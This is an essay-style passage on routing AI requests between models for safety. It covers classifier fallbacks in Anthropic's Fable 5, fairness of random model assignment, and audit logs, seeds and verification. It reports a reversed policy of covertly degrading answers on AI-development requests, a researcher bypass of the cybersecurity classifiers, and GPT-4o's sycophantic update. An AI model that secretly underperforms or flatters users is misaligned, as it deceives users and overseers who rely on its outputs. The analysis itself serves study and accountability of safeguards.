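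A test that blocks flagged requests measures only the m·h_main part of the formula. The other part depends on how Opus 4.8 handles the requests it receives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, reports that Fable 5 with its fallback performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. The router therefore removes the newer model's extra capability, and any remaining protection must come from Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

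When a request made through Anthropic's programming interface is refused, the developer's program by default receives the refusal with a category that explains it, and no other model answers. Developers can write their own fallback to another model or opt in to Anthropic's.

### How long a switch lasts

OpenAI's router chose a model anew for each message. Anthropic instead keeps the conversation on the fallback Opus model until the user switches back, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1. After the user switches back, the classifier may flag the same request again if it is still part of the conversation.

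A lasting switch gives better protection when a user splits a dangerous task into several requests. Suppose there are ten such requests and the classifier independently misses each with a probability of 5%. If the system chooses a model separately for each message, the main model answers at least one request 40% of the time. If the first flag moves the whole conversation to the fallback model, the main model answers a request only if the classifier misses the first one, which happens 5% of the time. However, a user who manually switches back to the main model gets more chances.

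A lasting switch also prolongs the effect of false alarms. If the classifier flags 1% of harmless messages, a router that chooses a model for each message sends 1% of them to the fallback model. If the switch instead lasts for the rest of a ten-message conversation, the average share rises to about 5%, unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory, so a document can trigger a switch even when the user's message is harmless.

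Users can turn off automatic switching in their settings, but the classifiers stay on. With switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Turning switching off doesn't change Fable 5's own miss rate. It lowers total harm only if some users with dangerous requests give up when the conversation pauses instead of sending them to the other model.

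Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model produces any output. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage are free. Charging gives persistent attackers a reason to stop, but honest users whose requests are wrongly flagged also have to pay. Anthropic says false alarms are rarest in the categories it charges for.

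### Hidden interventions on AI-development requests

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. If a request appeared to concern frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. According to the original description, which Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could modify the prompt, steer the model's internal activations or train its weights slightly further. Any of these changes produces a different policy, so the safeguard was also a switch, even though the displayed model name stayed the same.

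Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those few customers could be large. If every organization sent equal traffic and all the affected requests came from this group, at least 30% of the group's requests would have received weakened answers.

Anthropic introduced the restriction because Claude might speed up other AI developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the company argued that a technical barrier would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. Keeping the restriction hidden may make it harder to evade, because people who see a refusal know to try different wording. But it also means that an honest researcher whose training code performs badly cannot tell whether Fable 5 made an ordinary mistake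 or gave a deliberately weaker answer.

Goldman describes a backlash within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and so increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress.

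Howard's and Neyshabur's objections apply to any restriction on AI research, visible or not. The objection to secrecy is narrower and harder to answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports a concern that academic researchers would not be able to benchmark the model. Lambert himself accepted visible switching. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but said Anthropic was within its rights to use them and was being consistent.

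Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy within two days. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Requests flagged as frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The API would also return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

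### Benchmarks of a system that switches

Even visible switching makes a product hard to measure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers handled the switching. Artificial Analysis counted answers from Opus 4.8 in Fable 5's results, so its scores blended two models. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also found that the classifiers blocked nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

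A blended score is accurate only for the benchmark's own mix of topics. Suppose Fable 5 would score 80 on a test and Opus 4.8 would score 60. The blended score is 79 if Opus 4.8 answers 5% of the questions and 73 if it answers 35%, although neither model has changed. A 35% share is realistic for some tests, as Fable 5 refused about that proportion of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents.

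The evaluators on that test also found that the switch could happen partway through a task, and that only a separate log, not the response, recorded it. They therefore reported results for "untouched" tasks, on which Fable 5 had produced every answer. This keeps the fallback model's answers out of Fable 5's results, but it also leaves out the topics that trigger the classifiers. Safety evaluators need those topics most, so they must also test the fallback model on them.

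### Narrower classifiers and later models

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same vulnerabilities. When the main and fallback models have the same harm rate, H equals d·h_fall whichever model answers, so the miss rate has no effect on H. By Anthropic's account, this miss therefore gave an attacker little or no extra help.

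Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only this technique, not dangerous requests in general. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Under what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, which catches more dangerous requests but blocks many that are probably harmless. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

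In August, Anthropic loosened its classifier's restrictions on biology. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and ordinary biology lessons, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

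This is good evidence that users would see fewer interruptions, but little evidence of how the miss rate would change. Suppose 1,000 of the old classifier's fallbacks included 20 dangerous requests. A new classifier that flagged only 150 of the 1,000 could have caught all 20 or none of them. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (research that could serve good or harmful ends), but the announcement does not give a rate.

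By October 2026, the destination depended on the topic. Fable 5 and 5.1 sent biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A full calculation therefore needs a separate term for each topic k:

H = Σ_k d_k·[m_k·h_main,k + (1 − m_k)·h_fall,k]

Some fallback models have their own fallbacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 passes dual-use biology requests and some AI-development requests to Opus 5, and that both models may pass higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Both models block distillation attempts rather than passing them to another model. Anthropic is also adding signals about how much it trusts an account, so how a request is handled can depend on the user as well as the request.

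For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept most of the restrictions on dual-use cybersecurity work but allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.2 followed in November with the same basic arrangement as the original launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The October help page covers only Fable 5 and 5.1, so its list of fallback models may not apply to Fable 5.2.

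### Random assignment in tests and staged releases

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes choosing between models at random as part of these safeguards, or setting the probabilities to keep average harm within a limit. Their accounts cover only a few products, so another developer could have disclosed using such a method, or a company could be using one without disclosing it.

Companies do assign users to models at random for a different purpose, to compare the models. In an A/B test, a small random group gets a new model and everyone else keeps the old one. Because the groups are chosen by chance, any large difference in the results is probably due to the model. After the test, one model replaces the other.

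An A/B test can miss a safety problem, as happened in April 2025 when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, which OpenAI published the following month, describes the checks made before the release. The company ran its standard evaluations, asked experts to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The evaluations looked good and the users in the test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update a few days later.

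In this case, random assignment gave OpenAI a fair comparison of what it measured, such as thumbs-up ratings and how much people used the model. But people often like flattery, so these measures could improve while the model became more harmful. An A/B test can show whether a model stays within a limit on harm only if someone measures harm in both groups.

Detecting an increase in harmful responses takes a lot of data when harm is rare. A company must judge about 23,500 independent responses from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. It needs more if the test assigns users, rather than individual responses, to groups, because responses to the same user are correlated.

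A staged release is a mixture whose weights change over time. The company gives the new model to a small share of users, watches for problems, and increases the share in steps. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and a new checkpoint raises the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. At a 5% share, the checkpoint causes 500 extra harmful responses a day, compared with 10,000 after a full release. A slow release therefore limits the damage from a fault, provided the company detects it before the next step.

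During the release, the average harm rate over all users can meet the limit even if the new checkpoint's own rate does not. With a limit of 0.12%, the mixture in this example complies when the new checkpoint's share is 5%, with a harm rate of 0.105%, but would fail once that share passed 20%. A company that monitors only the overall average would see no violation in the early stages, so it should compare the new checkpoint's own harm rate with the limit before expanding the release.

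### Misrouted Claude requests

A mixture can also arise by accident. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes a fault that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. The fault began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

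The damage was uneven because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request reached a wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some of them got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Harm is concentrated in the same way when a company picks a model at random once per user.

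Anthropic was slow to find the cause. Its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two other faults overlapped with this one and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so it was hard to trace the reports to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems appeared.

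The incident affected the quality of answers, but the same kind of fault could break a safety limit. If a routing error raised A's share of the A/B mixture by 16 percentage points, from 25% to 41%, the harm rate would rise from 1% to 1.64% even though both models behaved exactly as they had in testing. A company that relies on a mixture therefore has to monitor which model actually answers each request, as well as the weights it has set.

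## Whether it is fair to treat users differently by chance

Suppose two people ask a chatbot the same question about combining two medicines. The company's draw sends one question to checkpoint B and the other to checkpoint A, and A's answer is dangerous. The person who got that answer could object in three steps:

1. A company should treat like cases alike.
2. The draw treated two identical cases differently.
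3. The draw therefore wronged the person who did worse.

A policy can meet a 1% limit on average harm and still treat two users differently by chance. Whether this is fair depends on whether treating people alike means giving them the same chances or the same results.

### Equal chances as equal treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turn the first premise into a mathematical condition called individual fairness. As in metric fairness, a distance d(x, y) from 0 to 1 measures how much two people differ. A classifier M gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is individually fair if

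D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y

where D is the statistical distance between the two distributions. As *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) notes, with only two outcomes D is just the difference between the two people's chances. Identical people must therefore have identical chances, and the chances of people 0.05 apart may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

A draw that gives every user a one-in-four chance of A passes this test, because D is zero for every pair. On this reading, the second premise is false, because the company gave both people the same chance and only the result differed. A fixed rule can fail the test. If it always sends one user to A and another user 0.05 away to B, D is 1, which is 20 times the permitted difference. Hashing has this problem too once the company fixes the hash function.

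However, users with the same chance of getting A can have different chances of harm. Suppose A always answers the medicine question dangerously in Hindi and never in English, while B is safe in both. The Hindi speaker then has a 25% chance of a dangerous answer and the English speaker has none, although most people would consider their cases alike. Dwork and colleagues prove that a fair draw stays fair after any later step that depends only on its outcome. A model's answer also depends on the prompt, so their result does not cover it. The company therefore has to check that the draw is even and compare harm rates between similar users.

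The probabilities themselves can also be unfair. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) examines classifiers that equalize error rates between groups by deciding at random, with a fixed probability, for people whose scores fall within a certain range. The probability jumps at the edge of the range, so two people with almost the same score can have very different chances. It may also differ between groups. A company that chose A with a higher probability for free accounts than for paid ones would likewise treat similar users unequally.

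Individual fairness also depends only on how users are treated relative to one another. Giving every user the same chance of getting A can therefore pass the test however dangerous A is, even if everyone is served A.

### The case for lotteries

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness sometimes requires choosing by chance. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed for reasons of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one without a lottery overrides the other's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

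Broome extends this to unequal claims. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has 49%, it seems wrong for such a small difference to leave the second patient with no chance. Broome therefore proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim. But a weighted lottery could also give the kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival over one with 99%, which seems very unfair. Jain and colleagues suggest giving part of the supply directly to the people with the strongest claims and allocating the remaining supply by lottery among people near the cut-off.

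Their second argument is that nobody can measure claims exactly. They used Swiss data to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year, so that those people could get help first. Only about 63% of the people in the top quarter of predictions stayed unemployed that long. They then trained 11 versions of each model on different samples of the data and gave a chance to anyone whom at least one version placed in the top quarter. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into a lottery and lowered the success rate only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

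A third argument is that when many organizations use the same model, randomizing can reduce the number of people rejected by all of them. If four employers each interview a quarter of applicants and share one ranking, 75% of applicants get no interviews. With four independent, equal lotteries, that share would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Jain and colleagues simulated lotteries that were only partly random, and the employers' estimates contained some independent noise. In one setting with more than two employers, randomizing reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by over 20%, with a 2% loss of expected utility.

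### Fair mixtures of unfair classifiers

A mixture can satisfy a fairness constraint that every policy in it violates. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) describes one classifier that accepts two-thirds of women and no men, and another that accepts a third of men and no women. Using the first for a third of cases and the second for the rest accepts 2/9 of each group. In another of the paper's examples, a mixture of two unfair classifiers is 75% accurate, while the best fair classifier of the same type is 50% accurate.

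Equal group rates are a weak defence against the original objection, though. Neither classifier uses sex as an input, but the first one rejects every man whose case it gets and accepts most of the women. A better example from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues has two classifiers that each accept half of the men and half of the women, so neither favours one sex overall, but they accept different women. If only one classifier were ever used, the same women would always be rejected. A coin toss for each case gives every woman a 50% chance.

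Randomizing can also make a fair classifier more accurate. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows this with a small example, scaled up here to two groups of 400 applicants. The first group's applicants all look identical on paper, and 300 are qualified. In the second group, 200 look promising, of whom 100 are qualified, and the other 200 are plainly unqualified. The classifier must accept the same share of each group.

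A deterministic classifier has to accept all or none of the first group, so it must do the same with the second, and it makes 400 mistakes either way. A randomized classifier can accept a random half of the first group and all the promising applicants in the second. Both groups then have a 50% acceptance rate, and the expected number of mistakes falls to 300. But under this constraint, the best classifier needs to randomize over at most one type of applicant in each group, so randomizing gains little when there are many types with few people in each.

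### Random thresholds when people respond to the rule

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study people who can raise their scores through effort, such as loan applicants who work to improve their credit. Suppose the pass mark is 0.70 and an improvement of more than 0.10 takes more effort than passing is worth. Someone who starts at 0.60 makes the effort and passes, while someone who starts at 0.599 gives up and fails. Zuo and Khalili prove that, under mild conditions, a fixed threshold violates individual fairness because a tiny difference in starting scores changes the outcome.

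They solve this by drawing the threshold from a spread-out distribution. If its density never exceeds L, two people whose scores differ by s have chances that differ by at most L·s. A linear program then finds the most accurate distribution within that bound.

The table shows their results on credit scores and on law students' bar exam results. The unfairness ratio is the largest difference in expected outcome between two people, divided by the distance between them. The F1 score measures accuracy in a way that accounts for both false alarms and misses.

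| Data | Threshold | Unfairness ratio | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Fixed | 4.421 | 0.986 |
| Credit scores | Random, loosest bound | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Credit scores | Random, strictest bound | 0.100 | 0.975 |
| Law students | Fixed | 3.164 | 0.680 |
| Law students | Random, loosest bound | 0.561 | 0.587 |
| Law students | Random, strictest bound | 0.175 | 0.545 |

Fairness reduced accuracy very little on the credit data but a lot on the law school data. The ratio compares people's chances, not their results. Each applicant is still either accepted or rejected, and if the lender draws one threshold at random for everybody, there is still a sharp cut-off that nobody could predict. The experiment is good evidence that randomizing can equalize chances, but it won't persuade someone who thinks fairness requires equal results.

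### A safer model is not a scarce kidney

The case for a lottery is much weaker here than when two patients need the same kidney, because a company can usually serve checkpoint B to every user. Broome considers a lottery a second-best solution when some people must go without. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness is perfectly achieved if all candidates get the same amount of a good, even if they get none. By that standard, giving every user the same checkpoint, whether A or B, is fairer than the mixture. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, gives lotteries even less weight, arguing that their fairness should count only after fairness in the outcome itself.

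Broome's standard doesn't determine which of the two models the company should give everyone. Under his theory, fairness doesn't itself require anyone's claim to be met, and Saunders (2010) objects to this in *Fairness between competing claims*. If users have a claim to reasonably safe answers, this objection favours B.

Jain and colleagues also restrict their argument to claims that compete with one another. They reject random verdicts in criminal trials because a court must judge each defendant on the facts of the case, not against other defendants. Similarly, a user's claim not to get dangerous medical advice does not weaken because other users want safe advice too.

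Parts of the case for lotteries apply here. If the safer model needs so much computing power that the company cannot run it for everyone at busy times, access to it is scarce. The argument about shared models also has some force. If B wrongly refuses nurses' questions about overdoses, and every hospital uses B, nurses have no other model to ask. Choosing the model by lottery would give each question some chance of an answer, although correcting B would be better.

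Public opinion is a further problem for companies that want to randomize. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 358 US adults what should happen when two equally good models disagree about a person. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways to resolve the disagreement. They picked a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that included one, and a random choice in 27.9% of the comparisons that included that option. In an exploratory analysis, random choice was about 11 percentage points more popular for rewards, such as flight upgrades, than for punishments. This fits the distinction between sharing out a benefit and imposing a burden. However, the survey did not ask about chatbots or safety, and a company can't have an expert review every message.

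Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask why a person should have to accept a bad decision from one model when an equally accurate model would have decided in their favour. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody has thought about, from a random one, which someone has deliberately left to chance and should be able to justify. The company with the A/B mixture has more to justify, because it knows that A is more harmful than B and uses A only because it is more helpful.

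### Equal risk beforehand, unequal harm afterwards

There is still a case for spreading a risk evenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The first option has fewer expected deaths, 0.9 instead of 1, but people concerned about fairness may prefer the second because it does not single anyone out. Likewise, choosing at random which users get A is fairer than permanently assigning A to one country with a quarter of the users, even though the average harm could be the same.

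Users face equal risk only until the draw. If a company draws once per user, it then knows who faces the higher risk. It could instead draw again each month. Over a year, users would spend an average of three months with A, whereas a single draw would give a quarter of them A for all twelve months and the rest none. With monthly draws, however, about 97% of users would get A for at least one month, so more people would face some risk.

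Even if a company spreads a risk evenly among its users, it may not be entitled to impose that risk. According to *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024), many philosophers believe people have a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm. The right cannot be absolute, since even driving through a town slightly endangers everyone there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each of them benefits from being allowed to drive.

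Whether the A/B mixture works to a user's advantage depends on how bad a harmful response would be for that user. Suppose one harmful response is as bad as losing w units of helpfulness. The value of each option per request is then:

- A alone: 1.0 − 0.04w
- B alone: 0.6
- The mixture: 0.7 − 0.01w

For users with w below 10, the mixture is better than B, but A alone is better still. For users with w above 10, such as people who rely on the chatbot for medical advice, the mixture is worse than B. No user who reasons this way would prefer the mixture to both models, though someone with w equal to 10 would be indifferent among all three.

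The calculation also assumes that all users face the same risk. If A is dangerous only on medical questions, people who use it for cooking get better answers at no risk, while people with medical questions bear all the risk. Giving everyone the same chance of getting A then does not create the fair exchange that drivers have with one another.

### Notice, consent and opting out

Telling users about the draw helps if they can act on the information. Someone who knows that an answer came from A can check it with a pharmacist. But a malicious user can use the same notice to learn which conversations are worth exploiting. A general statement that the company "may use different models" gives honest users little to act on.

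Consent makes more difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a driver cannot get permission from everyone in town, because any resident could refuse and so block all driving. A chatbot company can ask each of its users, but their consent covers only risks to themselves, not the risk to others if A helps a user make a poison.

An opt-out lets users with a high w choose B, but it can increase the risk for everyone else. Suppose all users send similar requests and half of them opt out. The company could then double A's share to 50% for the remaining users and still meet the 1% limit on average. Those users would face a 2% harm rate instead of 1%, perhaps only because they never found the setting. To prevent this, the company would have to keep A's share at 25% for those users.

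Asking for volunteers is fairer, because nobody gets A by default. It also partly strengthens the case for a lottery, because the limit on average harm allows only a quarter of requests to go to A. If 40% of users want A, not all of them can have it. A lottery could give each volunteer a 62.5% chance of getting A, and users who prefer B would face no added risk to themselves. The company would still need to measure harm among the volunteers, since people who ask for the less cautious model may send more dangerous requests. If A's harm rate among them were 8% instead of 4%, only an eighth of all requests could go to A, and each volunteer's chance would fall to about 31%.

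## Records, audits and legal responsibility for randomized behaviour

Suppose the user who got checkpoint A's dangerous answer about combining two medicines takes both and ends up in hospital. An investigator will ask which model answered, whether the company made the random draw honestly, whether anyone can reproduce the answer, and who decided to keep serving a checkpoint the company knew was over its limit. Each question needs its own records, and the company must start keeping most of them before anything goes wrong.

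| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Which model answered? | Exact version of the model, time, and reason for any switch |
| Was the draw honest? | Mixture weights in force at the time, and a random seed that the company committed to beforehand |
| Can anyone reproduce the answer? | Whole conversation, sampling seed and settings, serving software, number format and chip type |
| Who kept A in service? | Harm rate of each member, calculation behind the weights, and names of the people who approved them |

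### Which model answered

The log should identify the checkpoint by a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short string that a program computes from the weights file and that changes if any number in the file changes. A product name is not enough, because both checkpoints may carry the same name, and a company can alter a model's behaviour without changing its name, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's hidden interventions.

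The investigator's next step depends on why the request went to A. If a random draw sent it there, someone has to check the seed. If a classifier did, as in OpenAI's router, the classifier may have made a mistake. If neither did, the cause may be a fault like the one that misrouted Claude requests in 2025.

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that keeps a record of this kind, called a Decision Trace. For each safety decision, including decisions to let a request through, the trace lists the type of decision, the policy behind it, the evidence consulted and the outcome. A mixture also needs entries for requests that are let through, because when the draw assigns a dangerous question to A and A answers it, no safeguard intervenes, and a log of interventions alone would have no entry for that question.

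If the company kept no log, the investigator can only estimate. B never responds harmfully in the example, so A must have answered. If B had a harm rate of 0.5%, the chance that a given harmful response came from A would be

0.25 × 4% / (0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 0.5%) ≈ 73%

That might satisfy a civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, but it is little use to an engineer trying to find a fault.

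At 500 bytes per request, the basic records for a service with ten million requests a day would take up only 5 gigabytes a day. Whole conversations take more space and raise privacy problems. A company that does not want to keep them can instead store a hash of each conversation combined with a random value, which stops anyone from recovering the text by trying likely guesses. If the user later produces a copy, the company can check it against the hash.

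### A draw that outsiders can check

A company can easily blame bad answers on the random draw. The chance that five requests in a row go to A is (¼)⁵, or about one in 1,000, so among a million users who each send five requests, this will happen to about 1,000. A user who gets five bad answers therefore cannot prove that anything was wrong. The company could also send journalists to B and offset this by sending other users to A slightly more often, which would keep A's total share at 25%.

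A commitment removes much of this doubt. It is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope: the company publishes a hash of a secret number, which does not reveal the number but makes it practically impossible to substitute another one later. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) explains how airport security staff could select passengers for searches this way. For the A/B mixture, with unrealistically small numbers, the protocol would run as follows:

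1. Before the day starts, the company picks a secret number, R = 417. It publishes a commitment to R, the hashes of both checkpoints, and A's weight of 25%.
2. An outsider then rolls dice in public to get a second number, S = 266.
3. The company adds the two numbers to get the day's key, K = 683.
4. For each request, the company multiplies K by the request's number and keeps the last two digits. If they are below 25, A answers. Request 29 gives 683 × 29 = 19,807, so the digits are 07 and A answers. Request 37 gives 25,271, so the digits are 71 and B answers.
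5. At the end of the day, the company reveals R. Anyone can check it against the commitment, recompute K and repeat the calculation for their own requests.

The company commits to R before the dice roll, so it cannot choose a key that suits it. Users do not know R during the day, so they cannot predict which requests will reach A. A real system would use much longer numbers and replace the multiplication with a cryptographic hash, because anyone who saw a few results of this simple version could work out the key.

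The company could still cheat. If it chooses the request numbers, it can pick one that gives the result it wants, so it should number requests in order of arrival or let users supply part of the number. If it refuses to reveal R, or reports a fault and starts the day again with new dice, auditors should count that as a failure. When one draw covers a user for months, revealing the key also reveals which accounts get A, so the company should assign users afresh before it reveals the old key.

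A company that mixes random draws with classifiers may not want to disclose why it switched a particular request, because a user who knows that a classifier flagged the request can try to evade the classifier. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* discusses the same problem using the example of an airport where staff search everyone on a secret list and 5% of other passengers. Cryptographic methods can let passengers verify that the staff followed the rule without learning why they were searched.

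Even if the draw was honest, a log entry for A does not prove that A's weights ran. Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation exist, but they are far too slow for ordinary use. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites one system that takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and a response normally needs one pass per token.

### Why the same request can give different answers

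Even an honest company with good records may fail to reproduce a model's answer. Recording the seed makes the sampling repeatable, because the same seed always produces the same pseudorandom numbers. But identical requests can produce different text even at a temperature of zero, when the model always picks the most likely token.

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason answers to the same prompt vary. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so other people's requests can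 change one user's answer.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by one token, the rest can differ too.

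Batching can change a model's choice of token only when the top candidates have nearly equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's token choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed (0.19%), and in every case the scores for the top two tokens had been within 0.05 of each other. In a coarser number format that is common in deployment, 320 choices changed, while in a more precise format none did. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have a 61% chance of at least one change. A near tie between refusing and complying at the start of an answer is the most worrying case for a safety investigation, because the load on the server could then determine whether the model refuses.

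A test can also miss the effect. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's models, batching changed nothing for texts of 512 tokens, but a batch of eight changed more than half of the scores they measured for texts of 384 tokens. A company that tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that its service was reproducible.

Engineers can keep the order of addition constant, but this makes the model run slower. With that change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers were identical, and a separate speed test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version, which also accepts a seed for each request and so works at temperatures above zero. Results can still vary with the type of chip. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with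 the same type of chip matched exactly, but a different type gave slightly different scores.

### Checking an answer without repeating it exactly

A company that will not accept the slowdown can still let investigators check an answer. Karvonen and colleagues use the fact that many systems sample by adding random noise, generated from the seed, to each token's score and picking the highest total. A verifier feeds the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model, regenerates the noise from the same seed, and works out which token the model should have picked at each position. The verifier then measures how far the recorded token fell short:

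shortfall = (score + T·noise of the verifier's token) − (score + T·noise of the recorded token)

where T is the temperature. If the provider used the right model and settings, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and the shortfall for most of the others is small. Larger shortfalls over many tokens point to a different model, seed or setting. The test is sensitive enough to detect a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

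An investigator could run this check against both A and B. If B would have picked the recorded token at only 90% of positions, a 300-token answer from A would show about 30 mismatches against B and about six against A, which is strong evidence that A wrote it. The company should also derive the sampling seeds from the day's key. Otherwise it could generate several answers to a request, serve the one it preferred, and record that answer's seed.

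A successful check explains one answer, so the investigator has to sample many new answers from both checkpoints to find out whether A usually gives dangerous advice on this question or does so only once in a thousand times.

### Who kept A in service

Request logs do not show why the company included checkpoint A in the mixture. A linear program may have calculated A's weight, but people chose which checkpoints to include, set the harm limit, and decided whether any single checkpoint could exceed it. The company should keep the test results those people saw, the alternatives they considered (such as serving checkpoint B alone), the conditions under which they would withdraw A, and the name of whoever approved the mixture.

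If the company uses state augmentation, the live multiplier sets the balance between A-like and B-like behaviour on a given day, so nobody approves that balance. The log must then include the multiplier's value at the time of each request, and someone must be responsible for the range within which it can move.

### What outside auditors can detect

If the company does not cooperate, an auditor can examine only the text of the answers. Researchers have studied this problem mainly because some providers advertise one model and secretly send part of the traffic to a cheaper one. The methods they developed could also detect an undisclosed mixture of policies.

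*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how improbable each answer is under the advertised model. Honest providers use different temperatures and settings, which shift all the measurements together, so the method first fits one temperature to the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations out and raises an alarm if there are too many.

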